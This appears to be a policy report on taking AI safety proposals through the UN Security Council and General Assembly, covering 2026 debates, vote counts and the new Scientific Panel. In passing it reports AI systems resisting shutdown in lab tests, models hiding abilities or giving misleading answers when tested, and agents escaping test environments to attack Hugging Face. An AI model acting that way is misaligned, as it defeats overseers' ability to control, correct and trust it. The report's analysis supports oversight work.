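Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected new global controls, telling the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new governance structures. He wanted the UN to focus on sharing best practices that help countries build their own capacity. President Trump had taken the same position before the General Assembly the previous day.

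Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He was right that diplomats are poorly placed to design a test for loss of control. But Amodei had asked for better evaluations, which governments need to understand the technology, so Kratsios's argument is a stronger objection to hasty rules than to testing.

Kratsios's objection seems narrower than the one in the American speech of 2025. In the reported parts of his speech, he did not dismiss the risks as ideology, and he told members that the United States had acted to keep the development of "superintelligence" safe, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Washington was also discussing a notification system for AI incidents with China that week. The American position may therefore leave room for agreements that create no new authority over developers. For example, the United States might accept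 a shared method for testing models as a best practice if each country could decide what to do with the results.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more welcoming but less specific. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for governments to give development and security equal importance. China could agree to all of this without accepting a common test or a limit on its own developers.

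Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the warmest response. He promised that the United Kingdom would make control of AI central to G20 discussions when it takes over the group's presidency in 2027, with the goal of agreeing a single set of global standards. That gives the testing proposal another venue. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so the same disagreement could stop the proposal there, even though no country has a formal veto.

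The Council's meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, RMF24 reported.

### The case for hearing company heads, and what they gain

Miliband also argued for listening to the company heads. He said they were telling governments that nobody should rely on them to prevent disaster, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Their warnings deserve some extra weight because stricter rules could cost them money. They also know things about their unreleased models that outside scientists cannot check.

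The heads of AI companies also benefit from speaking at the Council. A company that already spends money on safety would like common rules that make its rivals do the same. A large developer can usually afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. If something goes wrong later, a company head who asked governments to act can say that governments share the blame. A warning about how powerful AI has become may also impress customers and investors.

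These motives are a reason to examine the proposed remedies closely, though they do not make the warnings false. Delangue recommended the kind of model that his platform distributes. Amodei recommended tests that a leading developer could probably pass more easily than a newcomer. Both may be right, but the Council needs other people to help it judge.

The Council is not well suited to questioning witnesses, because outside speakers deliver prepared remarks and governments mostly respond with prepared speeches. A parliamentary committee, by contrast, can ask follow-up questions and request documents. A host could partly make up for this by using the concept note to ask companies specific questions, such as which test result would lead them to stop a release. It could also invite a wider range of companies. None of the three at France's meeting was Chinese, although an agreement on testing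 or pace would have to cover Chinese developers to be of much use.

### The debates held by Greece and Latvia

Greece chose shipping as the topic of a Security Council open debate in October 2026. According to El Balad, Greece warned in its concept note that cheap drones, uncrewed vessels and cyber tools could let groups with little conventional military power disrupt trade at sea. It also asked how AI and satellite images could help states spot suspicious activity earlier. Latvia's ambassador thanked Greece for choosing a topic of growing importance (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*, 2026).

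The European Union's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, said in the debate that AI at sea must remain under human control and comply with international law, El Balad reported. Human control here refers to the systems used at sea and does not cover a general-purpose model that escapes from its developer. El Balad reported before the debate that China opposed extending the Council's role to certain maritime disputes.

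Latvia's debate on 24 November was broader still, covering every stage of a conflict, according to WAM. Guterres told members that they had a special duty to stop competition over emerging technologies from destabilising international peace, but he pointed to the Assembly's new bodies as the place for cooperation on frontier AI. The debate gave little reason to expect that the Council would take up Amodei's proposals, which it had heard two months earlier.

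### The informal expert group

Before the October debate, Greece and Latvia, with eight other Council members, announced an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. The group first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues.

Ten of the Council's fifteen members took part in the launch. El Balad gave the number of partners without naming them. The founders could be the ten elected members, with no permanent member among them. They could also include France, which worked with Greece on the Arria-formula meeting of April 2025 and on the joint statement that December. Russia seems the least likely to have joined, given its objections to a broad Council role. The United States and China lead the world in AI development, so if neither takes part, the group can still learn about frontier AI but will have less influence over the governments best placed to regulate it.

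The group's stated purpose is to discuss how technological change affects security and to exchange expertise. It cannot adopt decisions for the Council. Security Council Report had recommended a group with the same name in March 2026, explaining that it would be easy to start because one or more members can set up an informal group with broad support from the others, without a resolution or everyone's consent. The United Kingdom started one on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and other members started one on climate in 2020. In September 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation wrote that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a dedicated subsidiary body on AI. Setting up an informal group did not require that agreement.

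The group on the protection of civilians has, over time, helped Council members write protection into peacekeeping mandates more consistently. It meets mainly before the Council renews a mandate. UN officials brief the members' experts on the main dangers to civilians, and the experts discuss options but do not negotiate a text. If the technology group works the same way, its first effect might be an instruction to a peacekeeping mission to prepare for drones or AI-made disinformation. That would be useful, but a test for frontier models would be a much larger step.

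Security Council Report suggested that the group could also meet after a serious technology-related incident, a function more relevant to AI safety. If the founders accept the idea, a government or a company could explain an incident like the Hugging Face attack to the members' experts within days, without a public confrontation or a vote. A proposer should ask Latvia whether the group will hold such meetings.

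It is also unclear how long the group will last. Greece's two-year term on the Council ends in December 2026, a year before Latvia's, so Latvia will need a new partner in January 2027. A proposer who wants the group to take up frontier AI could start by approaching the incoming members.

### Results on the six-part scale

| Kind of result | Record of the Council's AI meetings, 2023 to November 2026 |
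|---|---|
| Words on the record | Many speeches and requests; a presidential statement on science in general, but none devoted to AI safety |
| Further meetings | One formal meeting a year from 2023 to 2025, then three in 2026, besides informal ones |
| Standing body | An informal expert group with ten founding members and no power to decide |
| Money | None reported |
| Binding duty | None |
| Changed conduct | None that can be traced to a meeting |

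Changed conduct is the hardest of these to judge. Amodei and Altman had both called for a slower pace before they addressed the Council, so Anthropic's promise to slow down when necessary is not clear evidence of the Council's influence. If either company does slow down, the Hugging Face attack or domestic pressure would explain it at least as well as a Council meeting.

The lack of a resolution after three years is normal for the Council. It first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and did not adopt a general resolution on them until 2013. At that pace, a first resolution on AI would come in 2037. Security Council Report offers small arms as a possible model for cyber threats, because members gradually found a role for the Council on the issue alongside the General Assembly. The model is less reassuring for frontier AI, because rifles changed very little in those 14 years,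 while Bengio told the Council in 2025 that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within ten years.

However, the Council acted on small arms before it adopted a general resolution on them. It imposed arms embargoes in particular conflicts and appointed experts to investigate violations. Its members have also taken up individual cyberattacks. In February 2020, Georgia wrote to the Council about an attack on its government, courts and media. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the attack in closed consultations the following month, then publicly blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied the accusation and the Council took no formal decision, but the attack had come before all 15 members within two weeks of Georgia's letter. If an AI agent entered a government's systems, that government could also bring the incident to the Council.

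## How to take a proposal through the General Assembly

Any UN member can submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly, and no state can veto it. It is harder to keep a request specific while dozens of governments negotiate its wording. Russia's draft on AI governance illustrates both points. It passed one of the Assembly's committees in November 2026, although most Western governments voted against it.

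### From sponsor to draft

Scientists, companies and campaigners cannot submit drafts, so they first need a government to sponsor theirs. The choice of sponsor affects who will support the text. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024 and, according to the Morning Star, gathered 123 co-sponsors, including China. Relations between the great powers are worse now, so a mid-sized country that both Washington and Beijing trust would probably be a better sponsor than either.

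The sponsor needs an agenda item to attach the draft to. It can propose a new one with an explanatory memorandum, but using an existing item is quicker. For example, the UN says the Second Committee's programme included information and communications technology for sustainable development when its 2026 session opened. Under the Assembly's rules, a state can also propose an important and urgent item mid-session, which would suit a serious AI incident.

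The sponsor then circulates a first draft and invites other delegations to informal negotiations. Many states negotiate in blocs, such as the European Union or the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. Delegates go through the text paragraph by paragraph and tend to prefer wording the Assembly has already adopted. They will resist a new phrase such as "loss of control" more than a familiar one such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", so it helps to look for precedents before suggesting wording.

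For larger negotiations, the Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who run the talks and write successive drafts. They often finish with a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026) describes two rounds of this procedure on two drafts about UN meetings. Several delegations objected each time, the co-facilitators adjusted the wording, and the Assembly adopted both texts in July 2026. The procedure helps a proposal that many states dislike only mildly, because each state must decide whether a paragraph is worth objecting to openly.

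Once the sponsor submits the draft, the UN issues it as a numbered document and other states can sign on as co-sponsors. If negotiations continue, a revised version replaces it. The committee's officers sometimes put forward the compromise text. The UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) names a vice-chair of the committee as the main sponsor of that year's resolution on information technology. That draft still went to a vote and passed by 174 to 2, with one abstention.

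### Choosing a committee

The Assembly has six main committees, and all 193 members sit and vote on each of them. Governments send different diplomats to each committee, and those diplomats bring the priorities of their own field.

The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. Its diplomats are familiar with verification and with agreements to notify other states of dangerous events, so they could easily understand a proposal on AI testing or incidents. But they would expect it to concern weapons or armed forces, so a sponsor would struggle to keep civilian frontier models in the text. The military part would also meet opposition. The Russian news site 72news reports in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) that Russia's UN ambassador has said his country sees no reason for further limits on military AI.

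In the **Second Committee**, which covers economics and development, the main question about AI is who gets to use it. Developing countries are numerous enough to shape the text, and many of them care more about computing power, training and technology transfer than about the behaviour of models they cannot afford to build. A safety request can stay in the text if it offers them something, such as help with testing the foreign models that their hospitals and banks already use. Otherwise it is likely to be cut to a sentence about trustworthy AI.

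The Third Committee handles human rights, so it would suit a proposal on surveillance, discrimination or AI systems that manipulate people, but would be a poor place for technical standards. Its texts are also contentious. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted 20 of them by recorded vote, then postponed the rest because of a procedural dispute over an amendment, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

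A sponsor can also take a draft **directly to the plenary**, the full Assembly, without going through a committee. The United States did this with its AI resolution in 2024. News India Times' *India urges urgent action to protect Palestinian civilians including women and children* (2026) reported that a plenary draft on the question of Palestine, presented by Senegal, passed by 151 votes to 8 on 1 December 2026. This is probably the best route for most safety proposals, because one text can cover misuse, loss of control and testing. But the sponsor has to organise the negotiations itself, which takes a mission with several experienced diplomats.

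### What people who are not delegates can do

An outsider's most effective step is to give a sponsor a finished paragraph. Diplomats in New York often cover several subjects at once, and few can write a workable definition of an AI incident. The best time to do this is well before the session opens in September. The Second Committee elected its chair for the 2026 session on 2 June, so proposers knew whom to approach by early summer.

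A government can also bring an outsider into its delegation. The Assembly's rules of procedure let each delegation include as many advisers and experts as it needs. A scientist in that role can sit behind the delegate during negotiations and explain what a change in wording would do, but works for that government and has to respect its position.

Non-profit organisations can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Companies are not eligible, but non-profit trade associations are. An applicant must normally have existed for at least two years. A committee of 19 states reviews applications, and any member can delay a decision by asking more questions. Organisations with this status receive passes to UN buildings and may submit written statements to ECOSOC, but they gain no right to speak in the General Assembly's main committees. For an AI safety group,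 the status is mostly useful for meeting delegates in person.

A side event is a panel or briefing held alongside the official meetings. An organiser who wants a room at UN headquarters generally needs a member state to sponsor the event. Side events work best when the delegates negotiating a draft attend while it can still be changed.

Co-facilitators sometimes ask for written submissions and hold consultations where outsiders can speak. Rwanda and Sweden did both in 2023 during preparations for the Global Digital Compact. Speakers usually get only a few minutes, which is enough to propose one change and explain why. If a written submission proposes exact wording, its author can check whether the next draft uses it.

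### Stating the cost

Under rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, a committee may not recommend a resolution that requires spending unless the Secretary-General has estimated the cost. The Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, must then have a chance to report on how the resolution would affect UN spending before the full Assembly votes. A sponsor who wants a new office to receive AI incident reports therefore has to win two negotiations, the second with budget specialists who may have no interest in AI.

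These specialists have little money to allocate. The UN's 2026 budget is $3.45 billion and largely follows the Secretary-General's proposal to cut resources by 15 per cent and staffing by nearly 19 per cent, according to the UN. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025. The UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026) reports that António Guterres warned the UN could run out of cash by July, and that five weeks of talks in early 2026 ended without agreement on urgent measures.

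Many sponsors avoid the problem by asking for work "within existing resources". According to the UN, the Assembly used this formula in 2026 when it requested a report on how states could better comply with their climate obligations. A similar request for a report on AI incidents or testing methods would cost little and would return the subject to the Assembly when the report was due. But the formula adds no staff, so the people writing the report would have to drop other work or do this work less thoroughly.

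A draft with a stated cost can still pass if enough countries want it. In 2024 Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, introduced a draft on international tax cooperation that came with a statement of its budget implications. The UN's *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* records 125 votes in favour.

### The committee votes on Russia's draft

When a draft is ready, the committee chair asks whether members can adopt it without a vote. Any delegation can request a recorded vote instead, which publishes each state's choice. The committee votes on any amendments first. A delegation may also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole text. States can briefly explain their votes. In November 2025, the Second Committee's chair limited these explanations to three minutes, according to the transcript in the UN's *Deuxième Commission,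 21e séance plénière* (2025).

Russia's draft reached this stage on 24 November 2026. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the result in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) shortly before midnight that day, New York time. EconoTimes gives 25 November, the date of the UN press release.

The 13-paragraph draft concerns support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly created in 2025. Russia presented it as a way for governments to review the two bodies' first year and confirm their support, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The Assembly would affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft also covers technology transfer, linguistic diversity,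 "digital sovereignty" and wider access for developing countries. According to Sputnik, it opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. None of the reported provisions deals with testing frontier models or preventing loss of control, so the draft illustrates the procedure but is not an example of a safety proposal.

The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, since it means that 183 states took part, the same number as in the vote on sand and dust storms at that meeting. But a trade draft approved that day also had 47 abstentions, so someone may have copied the wrong line. The UN's official list of votes should settle the matter; in 2025 it came out on 9 December.

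Abstentions do not affect the result, because a committee decides by a majority of members present and voting, and under the Assembly's rules a state that abstains is not voting. Russia therefore needed more than half of 136 votes. It won 58 per cent of them with the support of only 41 per cent of the UN's members. Most delegations did not vote for the Russian text, which undercuts the claim by Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, that most did not believe the opponents' arguments.

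| Draft approved by the Second Committee, 24 November 2026 | For | Against | Abstentions | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance (Russia) | 79 | 57 | 47 | 58% |
| International trade and development | 134 | 3 | 47 | 98% |
| Sand and dust storms | 179 | 3 | 1 | 98% |

The committee voted on 12 of its 13 drafts that day, so it was normal for Russia's draft to go to a vote, but the number of states that opposed it was unusual.

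### The reasons each side gave

Chumakov said that AI should serve the common good and that countries wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and regulating AI. These arguments have wide appeal. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for the Russian resolution, according to the Russian news site Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

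The opponents mostly objected to other things. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It may have meant open-source AI, because Chumakov acknowledged that critics had accused Russia of giving open-source technology too much attention. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had held substantive discussions. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

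The United Kingdom correctly said that the vote showed the text had no consensus, but this proves little because any state can break a consensus by voting against a draft. The European objection is more substantial. If the committee could reinterpret the two new bodies every autumn, governments that lost an argument in the Global Dialogue could try again in the committee with a different majority. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate process, and Chumakov said that he had removed the most problematic provisions during the negotiations. The opponents' votes suggest that the remaining text still confirmed their suspicions.

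Western governments may also have had reasons that they did not give. Chumakov accused some of them of opposing the priority for developing countries and the concern about concentrated technology. Hardly any government would say so openly in a development committee, and objecting to procedure is easier. But Mexico, which voted in favour, shared part of the procedural concern and called for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. This suggests that the objection was more than a Western pretext.

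Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing and least developed countries to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. A sponsor could learn more from this abstention than from most of the votes against, because Zambia did not reject the draft's aim and a donor's pledge to cover travel costs might have won its vote.

### When a two-thirds majority applies

Committees always decide by simple majority. In the plenary, Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two thirds of members present and voting for "important questions", which include the budget, certain elections and recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. On Russia's numbers, a two-thirds rule would have required 91 of the 136 votes, 12 more than the draft received. Its 79 votes would have been enough if 18 of the 57 states that voted against it had abstained.

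Russia's draft concerns development and leaves out military uses, so a simple majority should be enough in the plenary. A safety proposal could more easily require a two-thirds majority. If its sponsors describe loss of control as a threat to international peace and recommend measures against it, opponents can argue that Article 18 requires two thirds. That argument is weaker if the sponsors describe the same measures as technical cooperation on testing.

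The Assembly can also extend the two-thirds rule to further categories of question by a simple majority, so a dispute over the threshold can decide whether a draft passes. In 1970 a proposal to give China's seat to the government in Beijing won 51 votes to 49 but failed, because members had first voted to require two thirds. A year later the Assembly refused to impose that requirement, and Beijing took the seat. A sponsor who expects a narrow result needs to count votes on the threshold as well as on the draft.

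### The plenary

A committee's approval is only a recommendation. The Russian press announced in November that the UN had adopted Russia's resolution, but the full Assembly was not due to consider it until December. News outlets had not reported a plenary vote by early December 2026.

The plenary usually confirms a committee's decisions, since the same 193 states vote in both. In December 2024 it adopted 39 resolutions from the Second Committee, eight by recorded vote, according to the UN. Delegations can still change their votes or propose amendments, and a procedural dispute can delay a text, as happened to the Third Committee's drafts in 2025. Russia's draft would fail if at least 11 of its supporters switched sides, or if at least 22 of the states that abstained voted against it. Neither seems likely within a few weeks.

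### Adoption with or without a vote

The American AI resolution of March 2024 passed without a vote, but only with cautious wording. In it, members described AI governance as "an evolving area" that needed further discussion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Almost any government could agree to that, whether or not it planned to act.

Adoption without a vote can also hide disagreement. Argentina told the Second Committee in 2025 that it dissociated itself from every paragraph that conflicted with its foreign policy and would send the chair a list, according to a United Nations transcript. A state can let a text pass and later deny that it ever accepted the most important provisions.

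A recorded vote allows sharper language, because the sponsor no longer needs every government to agree. It also shows campaigners which governments object, so they know whom to lobby. Some contested texts have led to negotiations. In 2023 African countries put a resolution on tax cooperation to a vote in the Second Committee despite opposition from richer states, and the resolution started work on a UN tax convention.

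For AI safety, however, it matters a great deal which states are in the minority. Tax rules agreed by most of the world can affect many companies even if the United States stays out. A resolution on testing frontier models would achieve much less if the United States or China voted against it, because their companies build most of those models and the Assembly cannot oblige either government to act. A weaker text that both countries supported could be a better result than a stronger one that passed by 150 votes to 2 with both opposed.

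Sponsors do not fully control whether a resolution goes to a vote, since a single state can demand one. But they can prepare for a vote by putting the most disputed request in its own paragraph. A government that dislikes a three-day deadline for reporting AI incidents could then vote against that paragraph and still support the rest of the resolution.

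## What the General Assembly has set up on AI

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Scientific Panel assesses the research, and the Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. The Panel's first report, in July 2026, contains clear warnings about loss of control, but the Panel's members may not prescribe policies. At the first Dialogue, days later, governments agreed more readily on access to AI than on how to control it.

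### Two resolutions and a commitment

Resolution 78/265, led by the United States and adopted in March 2024, encouraged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Its suggestions included testing systems for risks before release and giving users and outsiders a way to report faults, misuse and incidents. The Assembly also called on states not to use AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. This is the closest it has come to setting a red line, though each government decides which systems that covers.

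Resolution 78/311, led by China and passed with American support in July 2024, called on richer countries to help poorer ones build AI capacity through training, infrastructure and access to technology. It also called for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries, which fits China's complaints about American limits on chip exports.

Both resolutions leave out military AI, and neither deals directly with loss of control. Resolution 78/265 mentions human oversight, but its example is the review of automated decisions. Such review would help someone who was refused a loan by an automated system, but it would do little for engineers whose model resists being switched off.

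The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 commits governments to identify and reduce the risks of emerging technologies and to ensure human oversight of them. That commitment is broad enough to include loss of control, though the Compact does not specify what oversight would involve. Its more useful commitment was to create a regular dialogue between governments and a scientific panel, which the United Nations describes as the first global scientific body on AI.

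### The terms of August 2025

Governments took eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Governments, companies, researchers, campaigners and others |
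| Who chooses them | The Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call; the Assembly appoints | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting |
| Timing | Three-year terms | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Output | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | A summary by the co-chairs; "common understandings" between governments from the second meeting |
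| Limits | Non-military AI; existing research; no policy prescriptions | Non-military AI; discussion only |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |

The most important limit for AI safety is that the panel cannot prescribe policy. Its members can report that developers mostly test their own models and that outside testers find faults the developers missed, but they cannot tell governments to make outside testing compulsory. They also work from existing research and have no right to examine unreleased models, so they depend largely on what companies publish about the newest systems.

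To protect the Panel's independence, the resolution allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and it bars UN staff from serving. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not bar employees of AI companies or governments, or require anyone to publish the disclosures.

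Governments also have no right to approve the Panel's text. In contrast, governments approve line by line the summary of each report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. That process can weaken the wording, but it also makes it harder for governments to dispute the text later. The AI Panel can write more freely, but governments can more easily ignore what it writes. The AI Panel's co-chairs still meet the full Assembly up to twice a year to give updates and hear members' views.

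The Dialogue's agenda lists seven subjects. The first is safe AI, and another is "robust human oversight", under which participants could discuss loss of control. The others include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source models, so the two-day meeting has limited time for safety.

Neither body has secure funding. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources. It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, and required that such gifts be public. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, and says it could not have done its work without them. The report does not give the amounts. The list does not include the United States, China or any AI company, although the resolution allows companies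 to contribute.

### The vote on the Panel's members

Guterres announced his 40 candidates for the Panel on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

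The Assembly appointed all 40 experts on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. Ukraine may have been objecting to the Russian expert on the list. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

The United States objected only in February, when the Assembly was only choosing the Panel's members. Six months earlier, it had let the Panel's mandate pass without a vote. The February vote did not change the Panel's powers, but it showed American companies and agencies that their government does not support the work. That could matter because, by the Panel's estimate, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Two of the Panel's members are American, but they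 serve in a personal capacity and do not need their government's approval to take part.

### What the first report says about advanced AI

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Each finding required broad agreement, but no member had to endorse every sentence. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa summed up the conclusions for reporters: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

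**Loss of control.** The Scientific Panel found that no reliable methods yet exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and cases of agents breaking them are accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use. Within two weeks of the report's publication, however, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which is much harder to dismiss as a laboratory effect.

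Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, set their own risk thresholds and choose most of the data that government experts see. The Scientific Panel contrasts this with the independent assessment required of drugs and aircraft. It also reports that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and can hide abilities or give misleading answers. Even if a law gave outside testers full access to a model, it might still behave better during the test than after release. Common testing standards, which Dario Amodei requested at the Security Council, would therefore need research into better tests as well as rules on access.

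According to one study cited in the Scientific Panel's report, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. On a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers when given up to two hours of work, but did less well on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this use of AI to speed up progress further, leaving less time to solve the control problem. The Panel is right to attribute this prediction to forecasters, because the share of code that AI writes does not show how much research judgement still comes from people.

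The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. On a test in which AI agents must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders benefit too. With the help of advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Scientific Panel reports that AI is also lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but considers the extent of that risk poorly understood. The ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei suggested to the Security Council therefore has less evidence behind it than a measure against cyberattacks would.

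The Panel had little time to write the report, and it shows signs of haste. For example, the summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the chapter on the economy uses 1940 for what is clearly the same statistic. This does not affect the findings on safety. A more serious limitation is that several of those findings cite the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that Bengio also leads. This is legitimate, because the Panel's job is to summarise existing research, but a sceptic could fairly object that the two reports do not independently confirm each other. The Panel adds the agreement of experts from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

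The Panel also came close to the limit on recommendations. It wrote that action on AI agents is needed, and that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for who controls an agent, but it did not propose a particular rule. Guterres, who was not bound by that limit, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026). A diplomat who wants a stronger resolution can cite the Panel's evidence and quote the Secretary-General on why it is urgent.

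### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

Governments formally launched the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, El Salvador's Egriselda López described it as part of a process meant to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

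Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend, or who came for other events that week.

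Priorities already differed during the preparations, when the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government whose country has few data centres and AI engineers may see missing out on AI as the more immediate danger, whereas universities and campaign groups do not have to answer to voters for slow growth.

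The main product of the meeting was the co-chairs' summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions require investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
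- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of these mentions loss of control, tests for frontier models or incident reports, although the Panel had covered all three a few days earlier. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so no government is committed to it.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reaches a similar view from the delegations' statements. It finds that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The statements contained very little on where governments could work to stop AI development from threatening peace or security. The scholars think universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

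Capacity-building could help AI safety if governments define it broadly enough. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Money for a regional testing centre would count as capacity-building and would also let governments check what developers tell them.

### Speeches to the Assembly

Presidents and prime ministers also address the Assembly every September, and their speeches are on the record even if no draft resolution follows. In 2025 President Zelenskyy of Ukraine described an arms race made worse by AI and asked for global rules on the use of AI in weapons.

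President Trump's speeches to the General Assembly show how little a promise made there may lead to. On 23 September 2025 he told the Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was notable because the convention has no inspection system, and in 2001 the United States itself rejected a draft that would have created one.

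AI might help find hidden weapons programmes by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. But vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories, so inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites, and states would have to agree to let them in. No working system or draft agreement was publicly known by early December 2026.

In September 2026 Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. In his 2025 speech he had offered AI as a tool for monitoring other countries' laboratories. The two positions can be reconciled, because international control of AI would mean monitoring American companies. Proposers may still find the 2025 speech useful, because it commits the United States in principle to verification in at least one field where AI increases the danger.

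### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Outsiders can sometimes address the Assembly too. On 22 September 2025, at the start of the week when world leaders gather in New York, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech to the Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, and over 70 organisations had signed it. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI that are workable and strongly enforced.

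The call did not specify the red lines. This made it easier to sign, since people worried about mass surveillance and people worried about AI systems that copy themselves could both support it. It also left governments with the hardest part, deciding what the red lines should be. The organisers offered examples separately, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot shut down.

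With a few weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement or begun formal negotiations on one. Some narrower rules, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, cover part of what it would. The European Union bans certain uses of AI within its market, such as some forms of social scoring. An attempt to open negotiations on autonomous weapons failed in November 2026. No international rule prohibits developers from building a system that can copy itself or resist being switched off.

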